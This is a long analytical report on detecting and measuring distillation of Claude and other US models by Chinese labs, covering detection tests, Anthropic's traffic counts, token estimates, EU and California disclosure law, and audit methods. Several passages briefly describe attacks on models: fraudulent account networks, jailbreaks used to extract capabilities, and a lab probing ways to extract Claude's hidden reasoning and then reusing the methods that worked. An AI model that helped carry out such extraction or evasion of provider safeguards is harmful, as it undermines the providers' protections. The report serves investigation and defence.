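A student should also be good at the same things as its teacher, particularly the skills that the student's developer targeted with its queries. An index like Epoch AI's can be used to measure this, because it predicts a model's score on each benchmark from its overall capability. The differences between actual and predicted scores make up the model's profile. Suppose Claude scores 8 points above prediction on coding agents, 5 above on software exploits and 6 below on visual puzzles, and a follower's model scores 7 above, 5 below and 4 below. The two profiles are similar on coding and puzzles. The mismatch on exploits doesn't rule out distillation, because the follower may never have asked Claude about them.

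Distillation can explain both a match and a mismatch, which is a weakness of the explanation. Other causes also produce matches. Models trained towards the same public benchmarks will all do better on those benchmarks than on other tests. Labs that buy tasks from the same data companies will teach their models similar skills, and perhaps similar bad habits. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can check the answer, so labs that rely on it will tend to produce models that are strong at mathematics and code, whether or not they have distilled another lab's model.

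The providers' records of which skills were targeted could make the test more precise. If a follower sent Claude many coding questions and few about law, its next model should improve more at coding than at law. But a lab asks for help with what it is already working on, so the follower has probably also hired programmers and set up reinforcement learning for code, which could produce the same pattern. It would be more convincing if one Claude version were oddly bad at some narrow task and a follower's next model became bad at it too, because the follower's own priorities would be an unlikely cause.

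### From detection to dose

A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the lab did not distil. To get the probability that it did, the test result must be combined with a prior belief, as with a model's wrong name. Chang and colleagues' test catches 79% of distilled models and wrongly flags 0.1% of others, a likelihood ratio of 790. A positive result should therefore raise a 10% prior probability that a lab distilled to about 99%. Chen and Du's test has a false-positive rate of 2%, so its ratio is at most 50, and a positive result would raise the same prior to at most about 85%. The error rates for both tests come from small models under controlled conditions, so real cases would be less clear.

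Knowing for certain that a lab used distillation would not show how much it used. Rawat and colleagues saved checkpoints of a student model during training and found that they could identify its teacher with their method after just 32 examples. Identifying Claude as the teacher of a Moonshot model would therefore not show whether the model had learned from a few dozen of Claude's answers or from millions.

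Further training can also weaken the trace of distillation without removing the benefit. When Chang and colleagues fine-tuned student models again on clean reasoning examples, the distillation could no longer be detected from the students' text, yet their score on a mathematics test rose by 4.8 points. A weak signal may therefore mean that a lab distilled little, or that it distilled a lot and then trained further.

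The amount of distillation doesn't determine the gain either. In Rawat and colleagues' experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 39.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Training on GPT-OSS's answers to about a thousand questions raised its score to 53.4%, while training on Llama's answers to the same questions raised it to only 42.6%. GPT-OSS also left the stronger signal, which is weak support for estimating the gain from the signal. But GPT-OSS's answers brought no major improvement to a Llama student of the same size.

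We also can't tell from the similarity of two models after training how similar they were before. Goel and colleagues trained strong students on labels from weaker models and found that the students improved most on tasks where student and teacher had made different mistakes (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy). If the same holds for strong teachers, a follower's model that already made the same mistakes as Claude would have improved less from training on Claude's outputs.

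A dose-response curve might help estimate how many of a suspect model's fine-tuning examples Claude wrote. Investigators would train copies of one base model on mixtures in which Claude wrote 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% or 50% of the examples and an open-weight teacher wrote the rest. They would run a detection test on each copy and compare the scores with the suspect's. The comparison might show that Claude wrote between 5% and 20% of the suspect's examples.

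The closest published results are still far from the evidence needed. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their own evaluation data, and its similarity score on general requests rose from 3.55 after one pass to 3.98 after two and 4.22 after three. But they tested the model on its training data, and they varied the number of passes rather than the amount of data.

Chang and colleagues varied the share of 1,900 training examples that were watermarked. Detection was no better than chance when up to 10% of the examples were watermarked, and exceeded 90% when at least 75% were. But the same teacher wrote all 1,900 examples, so every student was fully distilled and only the watermarked share differed. Detection also rose from 16% to 100% as they let fine-tuning change the student's parameters more freely.

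A curve would therefore have to match the suspect model's own training, including any reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning, and only the follower knows those details. Without them, investigators could draw curves for several plausible recipes and report the whole range. Even a narrow range would give only a share of the training data. Converting that share into months would require experiments that measure how much the examples added to the model's ability, and an estimate of how long the follower would have needed to gain that ability by other means.

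### What outsiders can run

Whether an outsider can run these tests depends mostly on whether the follower has published the model's weights:

| Test | With open weights | Through an interface alone | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wrong answers | Yes | Yes | Answers from comparable models as a baseline |
| Response similarity and identity questions | Yes | Yes | Answers from the possible teacher, for similarity |
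| Seen questions, from token probabilities | Yes | Only if it returns token probabilities | Questions the lab may have trained on |
| Reference-based test | Yes | Only if it returns probabilities for supplied text | An earlier model of the same family and the teacher's reasoning traces |
| Shadow models | Yes | Partly, if it will continue a supplied text | Logged questions and the compute to train dozens of copies |
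| Watermark | Yes | Yes | The provider's secret key |

A university group could run the shared-error test on Kimi K3, paying only for the queries. It could also run the reference-based test with an earlier Kimi model as the reference, but it would lack Claude's full reasoning traces, and the test would detect only what changed between the two Kimi models. The hardware is within reach of a well-equipped laboratory, since Rawat and colleagues ran R1 on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Training 50 shadow copies of a model that size would cost far more.

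Labs that publish their weights are easier to investigate. A follower that wanted to avoid scrutiny could keep its weights private, return no token probabilities and finish by fine-tuning on clean data. Outsiders would then have only shared errors and similar answers as evidence, and these are the likenesses that unrelated models show most often.

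## What the model providers' traffic records show

The company that runs a teacher model can count how many answers a student model's developer collected from it. Comparing the two models can suggest that one learned from the other, but it can't reveal that number. In 2026 Anthropic published counts of exchanges with Claude that it attributed to named Chinese labs. These are the most specific figures so far on the scale of distillation, but they measure access to Claude, and working out what any model learned from that access takes several more steps.

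### How a provider ties an account to a lab

Along with the text of a request, a provider sees which account sent it and when, how the account pays, the IP address the request came from, and metadata such as details of the software that sent it. These records don't normally include the name of a Chinese lab. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so labs there go through resellers, which run thousands of accounts under false identities.

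Investigators have to work out which accounts belong together, and then who is behind them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how it did this for the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Another sign is hundreds of accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, such as a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which would be harmless on its own. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs from a US government advisory, including accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately.

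This evidence can show that somebody is collecting answers in bulk without showing who. To identify the labs, Anthropic relied on network addresses, metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced metadata to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product roadmap. The roadmap is weaker evidence than the metadata, because several labs may be preparing similar models at the same time. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in all three attributions, but it has not published the records behind them.

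Google disclosed much less. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February, describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to extract Gemini's full reasoning. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the senders wanted to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. It named no lab, and said that such attempts came from companies and researchers all over the world. Google also said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces, so the senders may have obtained little of what they wanted.

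### The counts

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, it attributed another 28.8 million, made through almost 25,000 accounts, to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven Chinese labs and gives counts for five. The daily averages below are each count divided by the number of days in its period, with "May to July" taken as all 92 days.

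| Lab | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | over 150,000 | unknown |
| Moonshot | Before 23 February 2026 | over 3.4 million | unknown |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | over 13 million | unknown |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April to 5 June | over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
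| Alibaba (September report) | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

The totals cover periods of such different lengths that they can't be used to rank the labs. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. Extending that average to three months would give DeepSeek nearly 80 million exchanges, but that would be a large overestimate if Anthropic happened to report DeepSeek's busiest fortnight.

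Comparing February with September is also risky, because Anthropic may have become better at finding the accounts. That could explain some of the roughly eightyfold rise in DeepSeek's count. The same problem affects the two Alibaba figures. If the June letter was complete, Alibaba sent at least 122 million of its 151 million exchanges after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier average. Alibaba may really have sped up, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day, or Anthropic may have later found accounts it had missed when it wrote the letter.

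### From exchanges to tokens

Developers measure training data in tokens, so comparing an exchange count with a training set requires an estimate of how long the exchanges were. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects about the February figures, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, that gives roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. The supervised fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, a model he worked on, had about 20 billion tokens, and he thought ten times as much would be very reasonable. He concluded that the two labs had enough text to improve their post-training meaningfully.

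Epoch AI estimated 100 billion tokens for MiniMax alone, using the low end of Lambert's range and a cautious figure of 10 million exchanges. That is 25 times the roughly 4 billion tokens that were enough to distil R1 into smaller models.

Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report too few to matter for its next large model, and guessed that a small team had sent them without much of the company knowing. That judgement doesn't apply to the September figure, because at his rate DeepSeek's exchanges over two weeks in July come to between 120 and 300 billion tokens.

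For Alibaba, the same conversion gives 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 75 to 190 times Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. That would be 5% to 13% of the 30 trillion tokens Microsoft used to pretrain its model without an outside teacher. Alibaba has no obvious use for so many fine-tuning examples. Probably much of the traffic never became training examples, the exchanges were shorter than Lambert assumed, or both.

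NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the assumed length of an exchange. The advisory refers to "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which, read literally, means roughly a thousand tokens per exchange. This wording is too loose to replace Lambert's estimate, but at a thousand tokens per exchange, Alibaba's total would fall to about 150 billion tokens.

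Coding agents create a further problem, because the same text can pass through the provider's system many times. An agent works in steps, and its software commonly sends the whole conversation so far with each new request. Take a task with 40 steps, each of which adds 500 tokens. The finished transcript is 20,000 tokens long, but the 40 exchanges together contain

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 410,000 tokens.

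That is about 10,000 tokens per exchange, the bottom of Lambert's range, but a lab that saved the whole task would have only 20,000 tokens of distinct text. If all 151 million of Alibaba's exchanges were like this, counting only distinct text would reduce their total from 1.5 trillion tokens to about 75 billion. Agent tasks were among the main targets of Alibaba's campaign, so some reduction of this kind is likely.

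Anthropic bills API customers by the token, so it could publish the actual number of tokens Claude generated for each lab without any of these assumptions.

### Exchanges that were not training examples

Even an exact token count would give only an upper limit on how much of Claude's text in this traffic the labs trained on, because they also used Claude for other purposes.

Some of the requests came from the labs' own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently passed customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests, or about 30,000 a day, which is about an eighth of Moonshot's average daily traffic from May to July. Relaying can also produce training data, and Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least a portion of these exchanges, which could mean 5% or 95%. DeepSeek also relayed requests from selected users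 of coding tools. Xiaomi instead saved its users' conversations with its own models and replayed them to Claude for training data, without sending Claude's answers back to the users.

Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Z.ai, and says the company used most of them to clean text it had already distilled. A reasoning trace that Claude wrote and later cleaned appears in Anthropic's records at least twice, but Z.ai would want only the clean copy. Multiplying 3.4 million exchanges by Lambert's figure therefore counts much of the text more than once.

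Z.ai and Xiaomi also had Claude judge answers. A grade might be a single number at the end of a long request that Claude mostly didn't write. Alibaba also used Claude for engineering work, to help build its infrastructure and reinforcement learning environments. Another lab sent more than 12,000 requests just to test ways of getting at Claude's hidden reasoning. Most of them failed, but the lab then used the successful methods in a larger campaign.

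A developer would still throw away many of the remaining answers. Lambert says ordinary data processing uses a lot of computation to get a few good training tokens. He also warns that quantity is a crude measure of impact, since a teacher model's outputs sometimes make a student model worse for unexpected reasons.

### Where the provider's view ends

A provider's records cover only the request and the model's response. The later stages take place on the lab's computers, where the lab saves the response, trains on it and perhaps gets a better model.

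In a few cases Anthropic could also observe the later stages of distillation, because the labs used Claude for those too. It says that Alibaba converted Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data and used it to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had Claude write its distillation pipeline and then launch and monitor training runs. This is better evidence that a model's outputs were used for training than any of the accusations of 2023 to 2025 offered, with the partial exceptions of ByteDance's and Musk's admissions. But Anthropic has published its conclusions and not the code or messages behind them.

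The SenseTime records could be especially valuable because people who monitor a training run usually look at test scores. If SenseTime's engineers asked Claude to compare a model trained on Claude's answers with one trained on something else, Anthropic may already have a measurement of how much capability the model gained from distillation. Anthropic has not said whether such a comparison exists. Its claim that distillation brings significant gains rests on its own unpublished experiments.

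Anthropic also detected MiniMax's February campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently thought the newer answers were worth having. The speed also suggests that a follower can start collecting a new model's answers with very little delay, so most of its lag must come from turning them into a better model of its own.

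The traffic can only have helped models that were still being trained when it occurred. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, so none of its 12.1 million exchanges in July contributed to that model. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges run to the end of July, but it announced Kimi K3 on July 16, so those from the last two weeks of the month came too late to help. Explaining K3's position would require the number of exchanges made before Moonshot finished training it. Anthropic hasn't published that number and may not know it.

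The government advisory links traffic to particular models more confidently, but it is less careful about dates. It says DeepSeek distilled several American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used some of these models for later updates to R1 and V3, but the advisory doesn't distinguish between versions.

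It also says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was only about five weeks old when Moonshot announced K3, so Moonshot could have used that data only in the last part of K3's training. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's September report, which mentions just one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. The only attempt on Fable it describes is Z.ai's, which Z.ai abandoned. The agencies may have had evidence from elsewhere, or one of the two documents may be mistaken. The NSA, CISA and FBI also assert that distillation makes development timelines "significantly shorter", but they don't say by how many months.

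### Missed traffic and misattributed traffic

Anthropic can count only the traffic it detects. Operators strip identifying details from their requests, and some use credentials stolen from legitimate companies. Moonshot mixed account types, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Some customers also have agreements under which Anthropic doesn't retain their text. Anthropic mentions abuse of such agreements in its cases of biological research, and a lab that abused one for distillation would leave much less evidence.

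Resale is even harder to detect, because a lab can train on Claude's answers without sending Claude anything. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had got them from intermediaries such as apps and routing services. In Anthropic's records, these would look like requests from the people who wrote them. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to harvest the conversations. That seems plausible, although reselling Claude can also be a business in itself. The September report gives no count for either company, so the table omits SenseTime and has only the February figure for MiniMax. That doesn't mean either took less than the other labs.

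Each provider also sees only the traffic to its own models. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade answers to hacking exercises, which it had collected from another American lab's best model. Anthropic's records would make the campaign look like grading, while the other lab's would contain the answers.

Overcounts come mostly from resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic doesn't say how it divided shared traffic. If it assigned every request from those accounts to Alibaba, its count of 151 million is too high. Tracing requests to a lab's employee can also inflate a count, since a Moonshot researcher may use Claude for a hobby project.

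Automatic detection also produces many false alarms when traffic is heavy enough. To use invented numbers, a provider that handled 500 million exchanges a day and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would get 500,000 false alarms daily, twice Moonshot's average. Anthropic reduces this risk by looking at networks of accounts together, but it has not published an error rate.

The two kinds of error can be combined in one correction:

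true exchanges = exchanges counted × share correctly attributed / share detected.

If 90% of the 23 million attributed to Moonshot really were Moonshot's, and Anthropic detected half of what Moonshot sent, the true number is 23 × 0.9 / 0.5, or about 41 million. If only 80% were Moonshot's but Anthropic detected 90% of what Moonshot sent, the true number is about 20 million. No published evidence makes either estimate more likely than the other.

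The accused labs have not helped narrow the range. CyberScoop could not immediately reach the three labs named in February for its article *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude’s capabilities*. Alibaba had not responded to the state-run Global Times when it published Chen and Zhang's (2026) report on the June letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted a former SenseTime research director, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and attributed the accusation to anxiety about losing technological dominance.

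### What an auditor or pooled records could add

An independent auditor with access to Anthropic's records could settle several of these points with fairly little work. The auditor could draw 1,000 of the 151 million exchanges at random and sort them into answers suitable for training, grading, cleaning, relayed requests, engineering help and unrelated traffic. If 400 were answers suitable for training, the share would be 40%, give or take three percentage points, or between 56 and 65 million exchanges. The auditor could then remove repeated text from those answers and report how many tokens remain.

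The auditor could also test the attributions by giving Anthropic's investigators a mixture of suspect accounts and legitimate heavy users, with the names removed, and counting how often they accused legitimate users. To estimate how much the investigators miss, a friendly team could run a small distillation campaign through resellers and check how much of it they found. The records contain private conversations, including those of customers who thought they were talking to Kimi or DeepSeek, so the auditor would have to work under strict confidentiality and publish only totals.

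Pooling records from several providers would help most with cases like Z.ai's hacking exercises, where one company holds the answers and another holds the grades. It would also let providers estimate how much they have all missed. For example, Anthropic might have linked 1,000 payment cards to Moonshot and OpenAI 800, with 400 on both lists. Anthropic would then have found half of the cards on OpenAI's list. If it had also found half of all Moonshot's cards, there would be 2,000 in total, of which the two companies together would have found 1,400 and missed 600. This method, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that Moonshot uses every card with both companies and that each company finds cards independently. If both tend to catch the same careless operators, the overlap will be larger than independent searches would produce, and the estimate of missed cards will be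 too low.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already agreed to exchange information about distillation attempts, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Music Business Worldwide, though Anthropic believes that antitrust rules hinder this and has asked Congress for help. The White House also plans to pass information to American AI companies and help them coordinate, as ASIS International reports. The three agencies want to include cloud platforms and resellers' aggregation services, any of which can give a lab access to Claude. These efforts all aim to find and block accounts. Sharing tip-offs for that purpose would also spoil the payment-card estimate, unless each company first saved the list it had compiled by itself.

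Even complete records from every American provider would not cover distillation from open-weight models, which a follower could use instead of Claude. A lab that runs such a model on its own chips sends no requests to a provider, so outsiders can't count the answers the model generates.

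## Training-data disclosures, audits and investigations

The follower lab has the records that providers lack, because its engineers chose the teacher models, saved their answers and decided how often the student would train on them. Companies mostly keep this information private, but some Chinese researchers publish it.

In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents on distillation, and The Straits Times carried the findings in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write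 training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then training a smaller model to do the planning.

These are voluntary admissions of training use, and the Shanghai paper gives both the teacher and the number of examples, which accusers have seldom been able to establish. The paper appeared only two months after OpenAI released its preview of o1, which shows how quickly a team can work. But Reuters collected documents about distillation, so the number of documents doesn't show what share of Chinese AI development depends on distillation.

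An earlier Reuters review covered more than 80 papers and patents from institutions linked to China's military. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) describes how an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit used GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries for use inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China used Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a program that sorts social media posts for content moderation.

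A program that sorts posts does not compete with Claude, and even the Shanghai project is a poor guide to how much distillation would help a flagship model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026), about 39 times as many as Qwen2.5-72B. A weak model can improve a lot from ten thousand good examples because much of their content is new to it, but a model close to the frontier has already learned most of that content and might have learned the rest through later reinforcement learning.

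Publication is also selective, because a university risks little by naming GPT-4o as its model's teacher, while a company that named Claude would be admitting that it broke Anthropic's terms. DeepSeek did describe R1's training data in 2025, but denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples.

### What the law makes developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". This applies to open-weight models too, so it covers Moonshot and Z.ai if they offer their models in the EU. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025.

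In the template's section on synthetic data, a developer must state whether it created AI-generated data to train the model, or had someone else create it, and must name the general-purpose models on the market that produced it. An honest lab that had fine-tuned on Claude's answers would therefore have to name Claude, but would not have to say how many answers it used. Developers report the total amount of training text only in very wide bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A lab could add 100 billion tokens of Claude's answers to a training set of 5 trillion and still tick the same box.

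Some distillation might not appear in this part of the summary. A lab that bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, could list them as data obtained from third parties. AI-generated text from the web would be reported under web crawling, where the developer lists the sites it collected from, not the models that wrote the pages.

The Commission has been able to impose fines for breaches only since 2 August 2026, so developers published their first year of summaries without that threat. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab that distilled Claude therefore risks a fine if it hides this, but admitting it would be embarrassing. Even if the Commission forced the lab to correct its summary, the correction would identify the teacher model but not the amount of data taken from it.

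California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires less disclosure. Developers must post a summary of their datasets, including whether the system "used or continuously uses synthetic data generation in its development". Almost every large developer, including Anthropic and OpenAI, could truthfully answer yes. Developers must also disclose the sources or owners of the datasets, but a lab that had collected Claude's answers itself might list the dataset as its own. They can give the number of data points as a general range.

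Neither law requires disclosure of how the synthetic data affected the model. Complete and truthful answers could establish that Moonshot trained on Claude, but not whether this saved a week or a year.

### What an audit would examine

An auditor with access to the lab's own files could get much further. The useful records differ in what they can establish:

| Record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
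|---|---|---|
| Data inventory, a list of datasets and their sizes | Which datasets came from a rival's model | The lab may omit a dataset or give it an uninformative name |
| Source tags, labels on each example naming its author | The teacher and the number of examples | Tags can disappear when another model rewrites the text |
| Training logs | Which examples the model saw, when and how often | They may cover the final run but not earlier ones |
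| Checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training | How much the model improved at each stage | Other data from the same stage also contributes |
| Results of small trial runs | What a dataset added to a smaller model | A small model may gain more than a large one |
| Project plans and messages | What the lab would have done instead | Staff may have planned badly or optimistically |

The share of training data that came from another model can be quite different in the inventory and in the training logs. Suppose a lab's inventory lists 2 million fine-tuning examples, of which 300,000, or 15%, are tagged as Claude's. If the logs show that the model went through Claude's examples three times and the others once, then Claude wrote 900,000 of the 2.6 million examples in the training run, counting repeats, or about 35%.

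The auditor could check the tags against Anthropic's records. Both companies would split their texts into overlapping strings of words and convert each string into a short code, and the auditor would count the codes that appear in both sets. Neither company would have to show the other its data. The check would also detect answers the lab had bought from a reseller, but the count would be a minimum because it would miss answers the lab had thoroughly paraphrased.

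An auditor is most likely to find a measured effect of distillation in the records of trial runs. Developers often test a new dataset on a small model before training a large one on it. If Moonshot compared two small models, one trained with Claude's answers and one without, the auditor could get the difference from those results without training new models.

How many months distillation erases depends on what the lab would have done otherwise, which its project plans can show. For example, a plan might set aside four months to recruit physicists and collect their solutions, and a later message might cancel the recruitment because Claude's solutions are good enough. Together, the two documents would provide a rough estimate of the time saved, written before anyone had a reason to exaggerate it for politicians.

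*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why outsiders can't measure the effect of distillation by training a Chinese lab's model twice under identical conditions, with and without the distilled data. They have neither the lab's starting model nor its private training data, and the distilled answers are scattered across the records of several American companies. The training alone would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. An audit could supply the model and data, but someone would still have to pay for the training runs unless the lab had already made the comparison at a smaller scale.

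### Proving which data a model saw

A dishonest lab could give an auditor false records. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check the records against the model itself. During training, the lab saves checkpoints and registers cryptographic fingerprints of the checkpoints, the data, the code and the random seed that determines the order of the examples. If the lab later swaps in another dataset, the fingerprints no longer match.

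The verifier then chooses two checkpoints and repeats the training between them with the declared data. The result should match the second checkpoint, apart from small numerical differences between computers. Another check takes less compute. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, so it won't show this temporary improvement on data that the lab declared but never used.

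A lab that wants to hide distillation trains on data that it leaves out of its declaration. The check that takes less compute is then little help, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to try unless Anthropic provides them. Repeating a stretch of the training works if the lab used the hidden data in that stretch. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the lab secretly used Claude's answers in 10 of them. Repeating 20 stretches at random gives an 18% chance of including at least one of the 10. For a 95% chance, the verifier would have to repeat about 260, which takes roughly a quarter of the original run's compute. Supervised fine-tuning is usually short enough to repeat in full, so a lab could hide the answers more easily in pretraining.

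Even a perfect match proves only which texts the model trained on. If the lab had its own model paraphrase Claude's answers and declared the paraphrases as its own work, every fingerprint and repeated stretch would still match, so the verifier would also need to see how the lab produced its synthetic data. Because a lab could invent a plausible history after the fact, the method is much stronger for models whose developers registered fingerprints from the start than for R1 or Kimi K3.

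The verifier also has to see the weights and the data, which a Chinese lab would be reluctant to show to an American. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, could let the lab prove that it had trained the model as declared without revealing either, but they are currently much too slow for large models. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, proving one step of Kimi K3's training would take about eight years.

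### Who could compel access

An American court can order the parties to a lawsuit to hand over internal documents and answer questions under oath, which is how Musk came to testify about xAI. If Anthropic sued Moonshot, a court could order Moonshot to do the same, but Moonshot might not appear. Anthropic could then win by default without learning anything about Kimi K3. Chinese law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval.

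Courts have more power over intermediaries in the United States. CNAS points out that routing services such as OpenRouter, which pass customers' requests to many different models, hold the information linking each request to a customer. That information would help establish that a customer had access to a model, but not what the customer did with the answers.

Sanctions pressure a lab but don't give anyone the right to inspect it. The Commerce Department can put a company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to it. CNAS notes that the department does not currently treat access to a model through an interface as a controlled item, so a listing might not stop American companies from letting the lab query their models. CNAS wants the president to use emergency economic powers to close that gap. A lab facing sanctions might agree to an audit to avoid them, but American officials would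 have to offer that bargain.

The European Commission is better placed to ask for documents, because it can demand the technical documentation that developers must keep on where their training data came from, how they obtained it and how many data points it contains. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission would have to keep trade secrets in the documents confidential, so the public might learn only that it had found a breach.

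Chinese regulators have the most direct access to information about training data. Under rules in force since 2023, they can require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to explain the source, scale and type of their training data. They have little reason to share the answers with the US government. In July 2026, US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with their Chinese counterparts in Chengdu. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitment, a US official told Reuters. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers have since asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of training data. If the regulator defines the difference, companies may have to start keeping better records of which models generated their data.

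### What American officials have published

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of government departments a memorandum, NSTM-4. According to Asia Times, he wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) to extract capabilities from American models. The Next Web reports that the memorandum committed the government to sharing intelligence about these campaigns with American AI companies.

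Kratsios said the government had information to support this, but the memorandum doesn't include the records behind its conclusion. The number of accounts resembles the 24,000 that Anthropic had announced in February. According to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*, a State Department cable then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic had named the same three labs. The government may have had its own evidence, but readers can't tell how much of its case came from Anthropic.

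Kratsios conceded in writing that foreign actors who distil American models do not reproduce their full performance, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Distillation could still have saved them many months or very few, because it can help a lab match last spring's best models sooner without matching today's.

According to CNAS, the House Select Committee on the CCP found that major resellers, including CloseAI and BianXie AI, send traffic over networks run by the state-owned carriers China Telecom and China Unicom. Other researchers can check network routes, so this is stronger evidence than an unexplained statement of confidence. CloseAI also claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients, but that claim is advertising, and its customers could be using Claude for tasks unrelated to distillation, such as translating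 emails.

On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 to develop it. He alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching quickly between ways of accessing American models. Exame notes that he did not publish his evidence. Moonshot attributed the model to its own innovations. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) mentions doubts that 15 days were enough for large-scale distillation. The 15 days are counted from 1 July, but Anthropic first released Fable on 9 June and then suspended access, so Moonshot may have had somewhat longer.

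In the same post, Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, probably to train its models. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports both this allegation and the one about distillation. If both are true, the chips could also explain Kimi K3's quality, and Kratsios did not say how much each contributed.

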